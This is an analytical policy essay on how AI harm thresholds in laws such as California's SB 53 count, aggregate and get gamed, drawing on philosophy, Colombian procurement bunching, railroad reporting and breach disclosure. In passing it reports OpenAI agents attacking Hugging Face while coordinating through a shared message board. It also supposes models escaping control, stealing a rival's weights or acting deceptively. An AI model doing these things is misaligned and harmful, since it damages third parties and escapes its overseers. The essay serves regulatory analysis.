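| One flaw that harms a million users in the same hour | One | Probably one | A million |
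| The same flaw harming a million users over a year | One | Up to a million | A million |

For the criminals, the answer in the second column depends on how far back one traces the cause, and SB 53's wording points to the model's individual acts of assistance rather than its release. The flaw is harder to classify. A model that empties a million bank accounts in one hour has probably caused a single incident, while one that makes the same mistake in a million separate conversations probably hasn't, even though the flaw, developer and total loss may be the same. In the second case, the developer also has far more time to notice and fix the flaw.

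Many copies of a model can also act together. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated through a shared message board, so they look more like the two planes than like 1,000 strangers.

### Attacks and conversations in 2026

On November 3, 2026, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated software flaws at a scale "once unimaginable". *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws coming to light. Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using automated hacking tools, originally built for authorized security tests, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to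 commercial ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

The agency emphasized that none of the weaknesses were new. AI was making familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, so it added harm by increasing the number of ordinary incidents. Even if the attacks since September have cost more than $1 billion altogether, they would not meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk unless a single attack met it alone. The hacking tools can also work with different companies' models, so it may be impossible to attribute the total to any one developer.

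Other laws cover these attacks, but they mostly apply to the attacker and the victim. British prosecutors can charge the attackers under the Computer Misuse Act, and many victims in the EU must report serious incidents under NIS2. A developer whose model is used in thousands of small break-ins may have no duty to look for the pattern or report it.

The harms in the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide are large, and they are diffuse only because they happened in separate homes after separate conversations. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that offers chatbot characters, after the death of her 14-year-old son. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide and helped him plan it. More families sued OpenAI that November.

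If a court found that a chatbot had contributed to 60 suicides, SB 53's casualty threshold would still not apply, because it counts only harm from a single incident and each death would be a separate one. The deaths wouldn't qualify without the single-incident rule either. Encouraging suicide is a crime in California, but it isn't one of the crimes SB 53 lists. The law also covers models that escape human control, but a chatbot that answers its user in the ordinary way hasn't done that.

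Families can instead sue for wrongful death or for a defective product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let Garcia's product-liability claims go forward, treating the app as a product where the claims concerned its design. California's SB 243, signed a few weeks after SB 53, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Injured users can sue under the law, and from July 2027 operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. State attorneys general can also use general consumer-protection law. These laws can apply to a single victim, and they work well when someone has died and the family has the chat records.

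Casualty thresholds work less well when nobody can tell which deaths a product caused. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That figure measures how many people in distress use the product, not how many it harms. If a design change raised the risk of death by one in 10,000 for each of a million such people, about 100 more would die, and perhaps no family could prove that its relative was one of them. Lowering the risk by the same amount would save about 100 people, and nobody could identify them either.

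### Whether small harms add up

Philosophers disagree about whether many small harms can be as bad as one large one. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagined 1,000 torturers and 1,000 victims. Each torturer presses a button that raises the current in every victim's machine by an amount too small to feel. After all the torturers have done this, every victim is in severe pain. Parfit concluded that each torturer acts wrongly because of what they do together, even though none of them makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

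AI developers could be in a similar position. If 50 companies each release a model that makes fraud very slightly easier, each may be able to show that its own release made no noticeable difference. On Parfit's view, that isn't a defense if the companies know, or should know, that their releases together cause serious harm. His example supports adding up the contributions of many causes, but it doesn't show that trivial harms to different people add up to a grave harm, because each of his victims ends up in severe pain.

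In "Comparing Harms: Headaches and Human Lives" (1997), Alastair Norcross argues that preventing enough mild headaches can be worth more than saving a life. He points out that a much lower speed limit would save lives, yet most people accept a higher one for convenience. If they are right, small benefits to many drivers can justify some deaths. One possible reply is that each driver also accepts a small risk in return for the convenience, while the person who dies to prevent other people's headaches has not accepted a risk in return for a benefit.

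T. M. Scanlon argues against adding up harms across people. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he describes Jones, a technician trapped under equipment in a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for a large audience. Scanlon thinks the station must do so however many people are watching, because each person's objection should be weighed separately, and no viewer's is nearly as strong as Jones's.

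Ignoring the numbers seems wrong when the choice is between preventing one death and preventing a million people from losing their legs. Frances Kamm and Alex Voorhoeve have therefore defended a middle position, on which smaller harms may be added up only if each is serious enough to be relevant to the largest harm at stake. This allows lost legs, but not headaches, to be weighed against a death. Scanlon considered a similar view. It is hard to say where harms stop being relevant, because a long series of slightly smaller harms can connect a lost leg to a headache.

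Suppose a government office can prevent only one of these:

- an attack that would kill 51 people
- scams that would take $200,000 in savings from each of 10,000 retired people
- a billing flaw that would take $20 from each of 100 million users

Each money loss comes to $2 billion, while 51 deaths come to $724 million at the US Department of Transportation's value. Someone who adds up all the harms and accepts that value would prevent either money loss before the attack. Under Scanlon's approach, the office should prevent the deaths first, certainly before the $20 losses. Under the middle position, it should ignore the billing flaw but could put the scams first if losing one's savings is serious enough to weigh against dying.

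None of these views supports the single-incident rule as a measure of how bad a harm is. Fifty-one people who die in 51 different towns each lose as much as they would if they died in one building. Scanlon's objection concerns the size of each person's harm, which the rule doesn't consider. If an unsupervised model stole $11 from each of 100 million accounts in one operation, the $1.1 billion loss would qualify under SB 53, although Scanlon would probably regard each victim's complaint as minor.

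The question is harder when the small harms are risks. A flaw that gives each of 100 million users a one-in-a-million chance of dying will kill about 100 of them. Philosophers who refuse to add up small harms disagree about whether to judge such a flaw by the tiny risk to each user or by the losses of those who die. A legislator who looked only at each user's risk could end up ignoring all 100 deaths. Using the value of a statistical life avoids that result because it adds up the small risks.

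### The practical case for the rule, and its limits

The better arguments for the single-incident rule are practical. Without it, a model with a billion users that does each of them an average of $1 of harm a year would be counted as doing $1 billion of harm. Every popular model would then meet the threshold for catastrophic harm, and a rule meant for rare disasters would become a general AI law.

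A single incident is also easier to investigate. Investigators can examine one intrusion to find out what the model did, but for 100,000 scams they would have to repeat that work 100,000 times or rely on statistics. Society can usually learn from repeated small harms. After the first few hundred cases, a developer can change the model and courts can start awarding damages. An engineered pandemic may leave no chance for such corrections, so it makes sense to have special duties that apply before any harm occurs.

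This last argument assumes that someone is watching for the pattern and has a reason to act. A user who loses $20 won't hire a lawyer. Group lawsuits are meant for such cases, but companies can often block them with an arbitration clause in their terms of service, a practice the U.S. Supreme Court upheld in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). If victims sue and settle privately, other users may never learn of the defect.

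AI also makes small harms less independent, because a thousand copies of one model can make the same mistake on the same day. Human advisers make different mistakes, and a colleague or client will catch many of them. The single-incident rule treats the model's errors as unrelated unless someone can show that they form one event. The rule therefore seems sound as a condition for emergency powers such as suspending a model, but much weaker as a condition for reporting or risk assessment. SB 53 uses it for planning, so a developer nearly certain that its model would assist $5 billion of small frauds next year would have no duty under the catastrophe rules to plan for them.

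### Other ways to count

Legislators could add up harm over a set period, as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does over one year. A rolling period works better than a calendar year. If a flaw costs users $90 million a month from July to the following June, each calendar year includes only $540 million of the harm, but by the end of June the previous twelve months add up to $1.08 billion.

American product-safety law counts harms across separate lawsuits, with a very low threshold for reporting. A manufacturer must report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission when at least three lawsuits over death or grievous injury from a particular model of a product end in a settlement or a judgment for the victim within a fixed two-year period. A chatbot probably isn't a "consumer product" under that law, but the same test would be easy to apply to AI. A company knows how many lawsuits it has settled,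 and a regulator wouldn't need to decide whether three deaths were one incident. Because the periods are fixed, though, two settlements in December and two in January can fall in different periods and not require a report.

Any total also needs to be compared with the number of people who use the model. A model that does $1.2 billion of harm a year to a billion users costs each of them $1.20 on average. One that does $600 million of harm a year to 10 million users costs each of them $60, which is 50 times as much. This higher rate suggests that the second model is more likely to be defective, even though the first does more harm in total.

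Counting the people affected avoids putting a price on what happened to them. Under American health-privacy rules, a hospital must notify the government within 60 days of discovering a breach that affects 500 or more people, but can report smaller breaches once a year. The regulator still learns of the smaller breaches and can look for patterns without treating each as an emergency. A count also includes serious harms that involve little financial loss. In 2025 the FBI recorded 11,316 complaints of sextortion (threats to publish sexual images) from people under 20, with losses of about $115 each, a figure that doesn't reflect the seriousness of the crime. But a count treats someone whose email address was leaked the same as someone whose life was ruined, so it should include only people whose harm exceeds a set minimum.

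The European Union has gone furthest in treating the spread of a harm as a reason for concern. Its AI Act defines systemic risk as including foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain", that is, through the many products built on a model. The definition sets no casualty or dollar threshold and does not require the harm to come from a single incident. A flaw that reached millions of people through thousands of apps could therefore qualify even if it did each of them only modest harm. The risk must also be specific to the abilities of the most capable models and have a significant impact on the European market.

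The Act also has a more exact test for a "widespread infringement". One form is a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in at least three member states, where the same operator commits it in all of them at the same time and the cases share features such as the same unlawful practice. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to report such an infringement within two days. A hiring system that rejected qualified women in France, Spain and Poland because of the same fault could meet this test without anyone adding up the lost wages. The same fault could harm as many people in Germany alone and not meet it, so the number of countries is a rough substitute for the number of victims.

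## How thresholds are gamed, moved and defended

A developer that has to report losses above $1 billion is better off with an estimate of $950 million. It can lower the estimate by leaving out doubtful costs, treating one event as several, delaying the count, or choosing a baseline that makes its model's added risk look small. If the baseline is always the previous release, five releases that each add a modest 20% would together raise the risk to about two and a half times its original level. A high count instead helps victims who want to sue and prosecutors who want a longer sentence, and it would help a developer seeking immunity under Illinois's SB 3444.

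SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and no publicly known AI incident has come near its thresholds, so nobody knows how developers will count harm when an incident is close to one. There is a much longer record of how people respond to thresholds in public purchasing, railroads and data breaches.

### Too many cases just below the line

Economists use a bunching test to look for manipulation. Suppose a city must hold an open tender for any purchase it expects to cost more than $100,000. If officials estimate honestly, they should value about as many purchases at $99,000 as at $101,000. An analyst counts the purchases in narrow bands of estimated cost, fits a smooth curve to the counts well away from $100,000, and uses it to predict the number just below $100,000. If the analyst predicts 200 purchases there and finds 900, the excess is 700.

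Purchases may also cluster at $100,000 because people like round numbers, not because of the tender rule. Colombia's thresholds make it possible to separate the two explanations because they depend on each public body's budget and the minimum wage, so they rise every January while round numbers stay the same. For the smallest bodies, the limit for the simplest purchasing procedure was 36.4 million pesos in 2024 and 39.9 million in 2025.

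Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *Discretion at the Margin*, found 49,631 more purchases just below these small-purchase limits than a smooth curve would predict. In the last 5% below the limit, there were about seven times as many purchases as expected. The excess moved with the limit each year, and none remained at the previous year's limit. There was also no excess among consulting contracts, which go through the same procedure at any value.

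A second, higher threshold determines when a Colombian public body must hold an open tender. Purchases bunched below it attracted 3.5 bidders on average, compared with 7.0 for those just above it, and had smaller discounts (4.6% compared with 8.7%). Colombian law lets a buyer increase a contract's value by up to half after awarding it, and 46.2% of the bunched purchases ended up above the threshold.

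If buyers only lowered their estimates to stay under a threshold, the surplus of purchases below it would match the shortage above it. In Colombia, the shortage was 44% of the surplus for national bodies and 31% for local and regional ones. Splitting large purchases into several small ones would help explain the gap, though some buyers may also have made small purchases they wouldn't otherwise have made.

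American companies have reacted to a threshold similarly, but more mildly. Important parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 apply only to companies with at least $75 million of shares held by outsiders. Companies began to bunch just below that figure only after Congress passed the act. Those near the line seem to have cut the value of their outsider-held shares by only about $1.7 million.

Reported figures can also cluster near a threshold for innocent reasons. American hospitals that haven't finished counting the patients affected by a data breach often enter 500 or 501 as a placeholder, right at the threshold for prompt notice.

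The test needs many cases. The Colombian sample had 167,349 purchases within 50% of the small-purchase limits, while a threshold of more than 50 casualties should produce hardly any events. A developer could therefore understate its estimate of a catastrophe, and no statistical test would detect it. A much lower reporting threshold would produce enough reports for the test.

### Low counts without bad intent

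In 1987 American railroads had to report any train accident that did more than $5,200 of damage to their equipment and track. *FRA Needs to Correct Deficiencies in Reporting Injuries and Accidents* (1989), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, examined the records of five railroads and found that 52 of the 532 unreported accidents reviewed had passed the threshold. Two divisions of the Union Pacific had failed to report 40 of their 91 reportable accidents. Across 171 accidents, the railroads had put the damage at $6.8 million, while their own repair and safety records showed $10.3 million.

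The auditors blamed weak procedures and didn't accuse the railroads of hiding accidents. Three railroads had relied on estimates that staff made at the scene, which were often too low. Repair shops usually had better figures within a day or two, but the safety offices didn't use them. A fourth railroad, the Chicago and North Western, waited for the repair shops' figures. The auditors checked 20 of its unreported accidents and found none that should have been reported.

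Injury reports also understated severity. The regulator classed an injury as severe if the worker missed at least ten workdays, and used the reported figures to decide how many inspectors it needed. For 180 injuries at three railroads, its data showed 51 severe cases, while the railroads' own records showed 90. The first estimate of missed workdays was made before all of them had been missed, and nobody had to update it.

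The first estimate of an AI incident will probably be too low for the same reason. SB 53 allows a developer to amend a report but doesn't appear to require it to keep counting the damage. A developer that estimates the damage at $700 million in the first week could stop there without lying.

Better procedures haven't ended the problem on the railroads. Decades later, auditors found that the regulator still relied largely on the companies' own reports and lacked standard procedures for checking them, according to Informed Infrastructure's *FRA Has Taken Steps To Improve Safety Data Reporting*. When ProPublica investigated unreported worker injuries, the railroads denied any failure to report, mostly saying that the cases didn't meet the reporting rules or that they didn't believe the injuries had happened at work. Outsiders have difficulty settling such disputes because the company holds much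 of the evidence.

### Choosing the date of discovery

US state laws require companies to disclose a data breach within a set time, and regulators often rely on the company's own date of discovery. In *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, Lin and She (2025) looked for signs that managers had known earlier than the reported date by tracking insiders' share sales around 250 incidents from 2010 to 2021. Sales jumped in the ten trading days before the reported discovery date, then fell back to normal. The jump also appeared in a comparison with similar companies that had never had an incident.

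In about 24% of the incidents, insiders sold more shares than usual before the reported date. This evidence is indirect because executives sell shares for many reasons, but the pattern was stronger for severe incidents and for companies facing a deadline. Companies with suspicious dates also tended to file late in the permitted period and to describe their repairs in more detail. This suggests they wanted time to fix the problem before disclosing it, which is partly defensible because announcing an open security hole can invite more attackers.

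Some companies don't disclose cyberattacks. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later exposed. In the month an attack was discovered, share prices fell by about 0.7% if the company had disclosed it and 3.6% if the company had withheld it. The withheld attacks may have been worse, or investors may have punished the concealment. The comparison excludes attacks that were never exposed.

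SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. Where an incident counts only if it causes harm, a developer could say it had not discovered the incident until it confirmed the injuries or added up the losses. Starting the period when the developer first detects a break-in or a loss of control would leave less room for argument.

In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations raised the opposite concern, that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. A short first notice followed by required updates would largely address both concerns.

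Lin and She found that a high risk of lawsuits and strong internal controls, such as whistleblower programs, made false dates less likely. SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers, but in 2025 legislators removed that protection for contractors, including outside testers and auditors, who might notice a false date.

### The $79,449 document

A well-known inflated loss in computer crime comes from the 1990 prosecution of Craig Neidorf, a student who co-edited an electronic newsletter called *Phrack*. He had published an edited version of a document about the 911 emergency service that a hacker had copied from the telephone company BellSouth. Federal prosecutors' charges against him included transporting stolen property across state lines, a crime that requires property worth at least $5,000. BellSouth valued the document at $79,449.

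Bruce Sterling gives the calculation in *The Hacker Crackdown* (1992). About $17,000 was for writing, editing, printing and distributing the document. The remaining $62,000 covered the equipment and software used to produce it, including $31,000 for a computer workstation and $22,000 for publishing software. BellSouth still had the equipment, the software and the document. At the trial in July 1990, the defense showed that anybody could order similar information from a telephone-industry catalog for about $13. The prosecutors dropped the case within a week.

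BellSouth had counted what it cost to make the document, which is very different from what it lost when somebody copied it. AI companies could easily have the same dispute. Suppose an unsupervised model steals the weights of a model that a rival company spent $2 billion training. The rival might claim a $2 billion loss, while the developer of the model that stole the weights could answer that the rival still has them and has lost nothing. SB 53 covers damage to, or loss of, intangible property, but it doesn't specify how a court should value a copy.

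A simple way to check a high loss figure is to compare it with what the victim told its shareholders and insurers. If a company reports a $50 million loss to a prosecutor but mentions no significant loss in its accounts, the discrepancy needs an explanation.

### How SB 53's definition changed in 2025

Developers, advocates and legislators can also change a threshold before it becomes law. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized SB 53's casualty threshold as more than 100 deaths, and in September it summarized the threshold as more than 50. Both versions of the bill also counted serious injuries.

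| Provision | Text of July 8 | After the July amendments | Text of September 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Damage above $1 billion | To rights in money or property | To property, or loss of it | The same, ignoring falls in equity value |
| Harms that count together | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | The same | One incident |
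| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists one | The same | The model conducts one without meaningful human oversight |
| Reportable theft of weights | Any | Any | Only with death or bodily injury |
| Reportable loss of control | With death, injury or damage to rights in money or property | With death, injury, or damage to or loss of property | Only with death or bodily injury |
| Model first reaches a developer's own danger threshold | Not reportable | Reportable | Not reportable |
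| Outside audits | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |

In July, Senator Scott Wiener agreed to amendments that halved the bill's casualty figure. The committee said the amendments would "tighten and strengthen" the bill. It explained why it wanted audits and a revenue test for developers, but gave no reason for the new casualty figure.

By September, legislators had kept the figure but narrowed much of the text around it and excluded risks from publicly available information. The committee said the changes were made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators had raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, but the trade groups still objected to a test based on company size, because a small company can also build a dangerous model.

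The changes had opposite effects. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model's help to shut down a hospital network, and 60 patients suffer serious injuries. The attack would have been too small to count under the July 8 text. It would have counted after the July amendments, because the threshold was now 50 and the list of causes included assisting in a cyberattack. The September changes would have excluded it because the gang directed the attack.

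The final version's incident-reporting requirements are narrower than July's. The July wording on loss of control covered any amount of property damage, so OpenAI might have had to report its agents' 2026 attack on Hugging Face if the attack had damaged any data or systems. The July category for deceptive models also didn't require the deception to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, a condition added later. Under the July amendments, OpenAI would probably also have had to tell the state when Astra reached its Critical threshold, which OpenAI announced publicly anyway.

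Negotiators had also changed the role of the harm threshold in SB 1047 a year earlier. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), the state could originally have sued over negligent safety practices alone, but Anthropic asked for an amendment that let the attorney general sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already happened. Brookings considered this the most significant of all the amendments, though it did not change the bill's dollar figure.

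### When inflation moves the line

At 3% inflation, $1 billion in ten years will buy what $744 million buys today. Today, an attack that destroyed $800 million of equipment would fall short of SB 53's $1 billion threshold. In ten years, the same equipment would cost about $1.08 billion, so the same attack would meet it. SB 53 will therefore gradually cover smaller disasters without a vote. This matters little while the result is mostly more planning, but under SB 3444 the same drift would extend a developer's immunity.

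Officials could raise the FRONTIER Act's coverage thresholds but not its harm figures. If they raised the thresholds to keep up with inflation, the act could cover fewer developers, while the fixed harm figures would apply to smaller disasters as prices rose. The U.S. House text requires a Commerce Department official to review the coverage thresholds at least every two years.

The California committee thought developers might learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, but the official couldn't lower the computing threshold even if that happened. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to change what a threshold measures as well as update its value.

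American railroad law has had an adjustable accident-reporting threshold for decades. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Railroad Equipment Accident/Incident Reporting Threshold* lists the figure for each year, which rose from $6,300 in 1996 to $10,500 in 2014. The agency then set it at $10,700 for 2017. The adjustments are meant to keep accident counts comparable, so that an increase in reports doesn't simply reflect higher locomotive prices and wages.

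An indexed threshold can stop keeping up with costs if the data behind it is discontinued. In 2001 the Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped collecting the railroad wage data used in the formula for the Federal Railroad Administration's accident-reporting threshold, and the agency had to find another source and write a new formula. The threshold stayed at $6,700 from 2002 to 2005, then rose 15% to $7,700. During the freeze, rising costs would have pushed some minor accidents above the threshold.

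The Federal Railroad Administration (2019) proposed another revision of the formula and an annual notice of the new threshold. *49 USC 20901* generally requires the calculation to use publicly available government data, which makes it harder to adjust the index to suit the railroads.

A similar rule for SB 53 would be simple to write, since general price indexes are unlikely to disappear. It wouldn't stop gaming, however. Colombia's thresholds rise every year, and the cluster of purchases just below them moves up with them.

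### Remedies and their costs

A list of which costs count would have helped in Neidorf's case, because few drafters would include the price of a workstation that the victim still owns. But every list leaves out some costs. In the 1980s the railroads counted only damage to railroad property, so a derailment that destroyed a house beside the track could fall below the money threshold. The list should also specify the type of estimate to use, since guesses at the scene differed enough from repair shops' figures to let dozens of accidents go unreported.

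Rules against splitting contracts or incidents to stay under a threshold work best if later amounts still count toward the total. In Colombia, applying the threshold to a contract's final value would catch buyers who award a small contract and then enlarge it. Extending NIS2's rule on repeated incidents to AI, however, would leave developers unsure for months whether an incident will count toward a reportable total, and lawyers would argue about which incidents share a root cause.

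Independent assessors have less reason to underestimate harm, provided that the developer doesn't control their income. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to have yearly audits of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. It would bar the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, but the developer would choose the auditor and could pay for the work. An auditor who hopes to be hired again may be reluctant to report problems. Qualified auditors are also scarce, which is why the July version of SB 53 would have delayed audits until 2030.

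Assessors should check a company's counting methods as well as its totals. GAO found that railroad inspectors corrected individual injury reports but usually missed the poor procedures behind the errors, and had no authority to penalize those procedures. A regulator could ask an AI developer before any attack how it would estimate the losses, who would approve the figure and when they would revise it, so that the developer has to answer before it knows which method would give the lowest number.

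Near-miss reporting avoids much of the counting of harm, because an event can be reportable even if nobody was hurt. Bommasani and colleagues describe such a system in American aviation, where NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the regulator so that people can report mistakes without going directly to the agency that might punish them. Near-miss reporting produces a large number of reports, many of them trivial, and confidentiality can keep the public from learning about a serious problem. AI developers may also disagree about what a near miss is, so the rule would need examples, such as a model getting out of a test environment.

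When a rule has several reporting triggers, understating one figure is less likely to avoid a report. A railroad that underestimated the damage from a collision still had to report any death, any injury that needed more than first aid, and any accident at a road crossing. More triggers mean more paperwork, though, and they help only if they measure different things. Most of SB 53's reporting triggers require actual harm, so an event that hurts nobody may meet none of those.

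Officials can also have discretion to act below a threshold, so a low count doesn't guarantee a company's safety. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has this discretion over data breaches, and its civil rights office announced that it would investigate more breaches affecting fewer than 500 people because their causes can reveal wider failures (OCR, 2016). Yet in its 2024 breach report to Congress, HHS listed investigations into every reported breach affecting 500 or more people and only two of the smaller ones. The smaller breaches had affected 340,618 people in total.

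Officials with discretion may fail to act, as could happen in terrorism insurance if the Treasury delays a decision. Discretion also makes the law less predictable, and predictability was one of the main reasons for having a numerical threshold. A regulator could reduce both problems by investigating a random sample of cases below the threshold, perhaps one in 50, under a published rule. Some companies would be investigated over trivial incidents, but a hospital that reported 499 patients could no longer be almost certain of avoiding a check.
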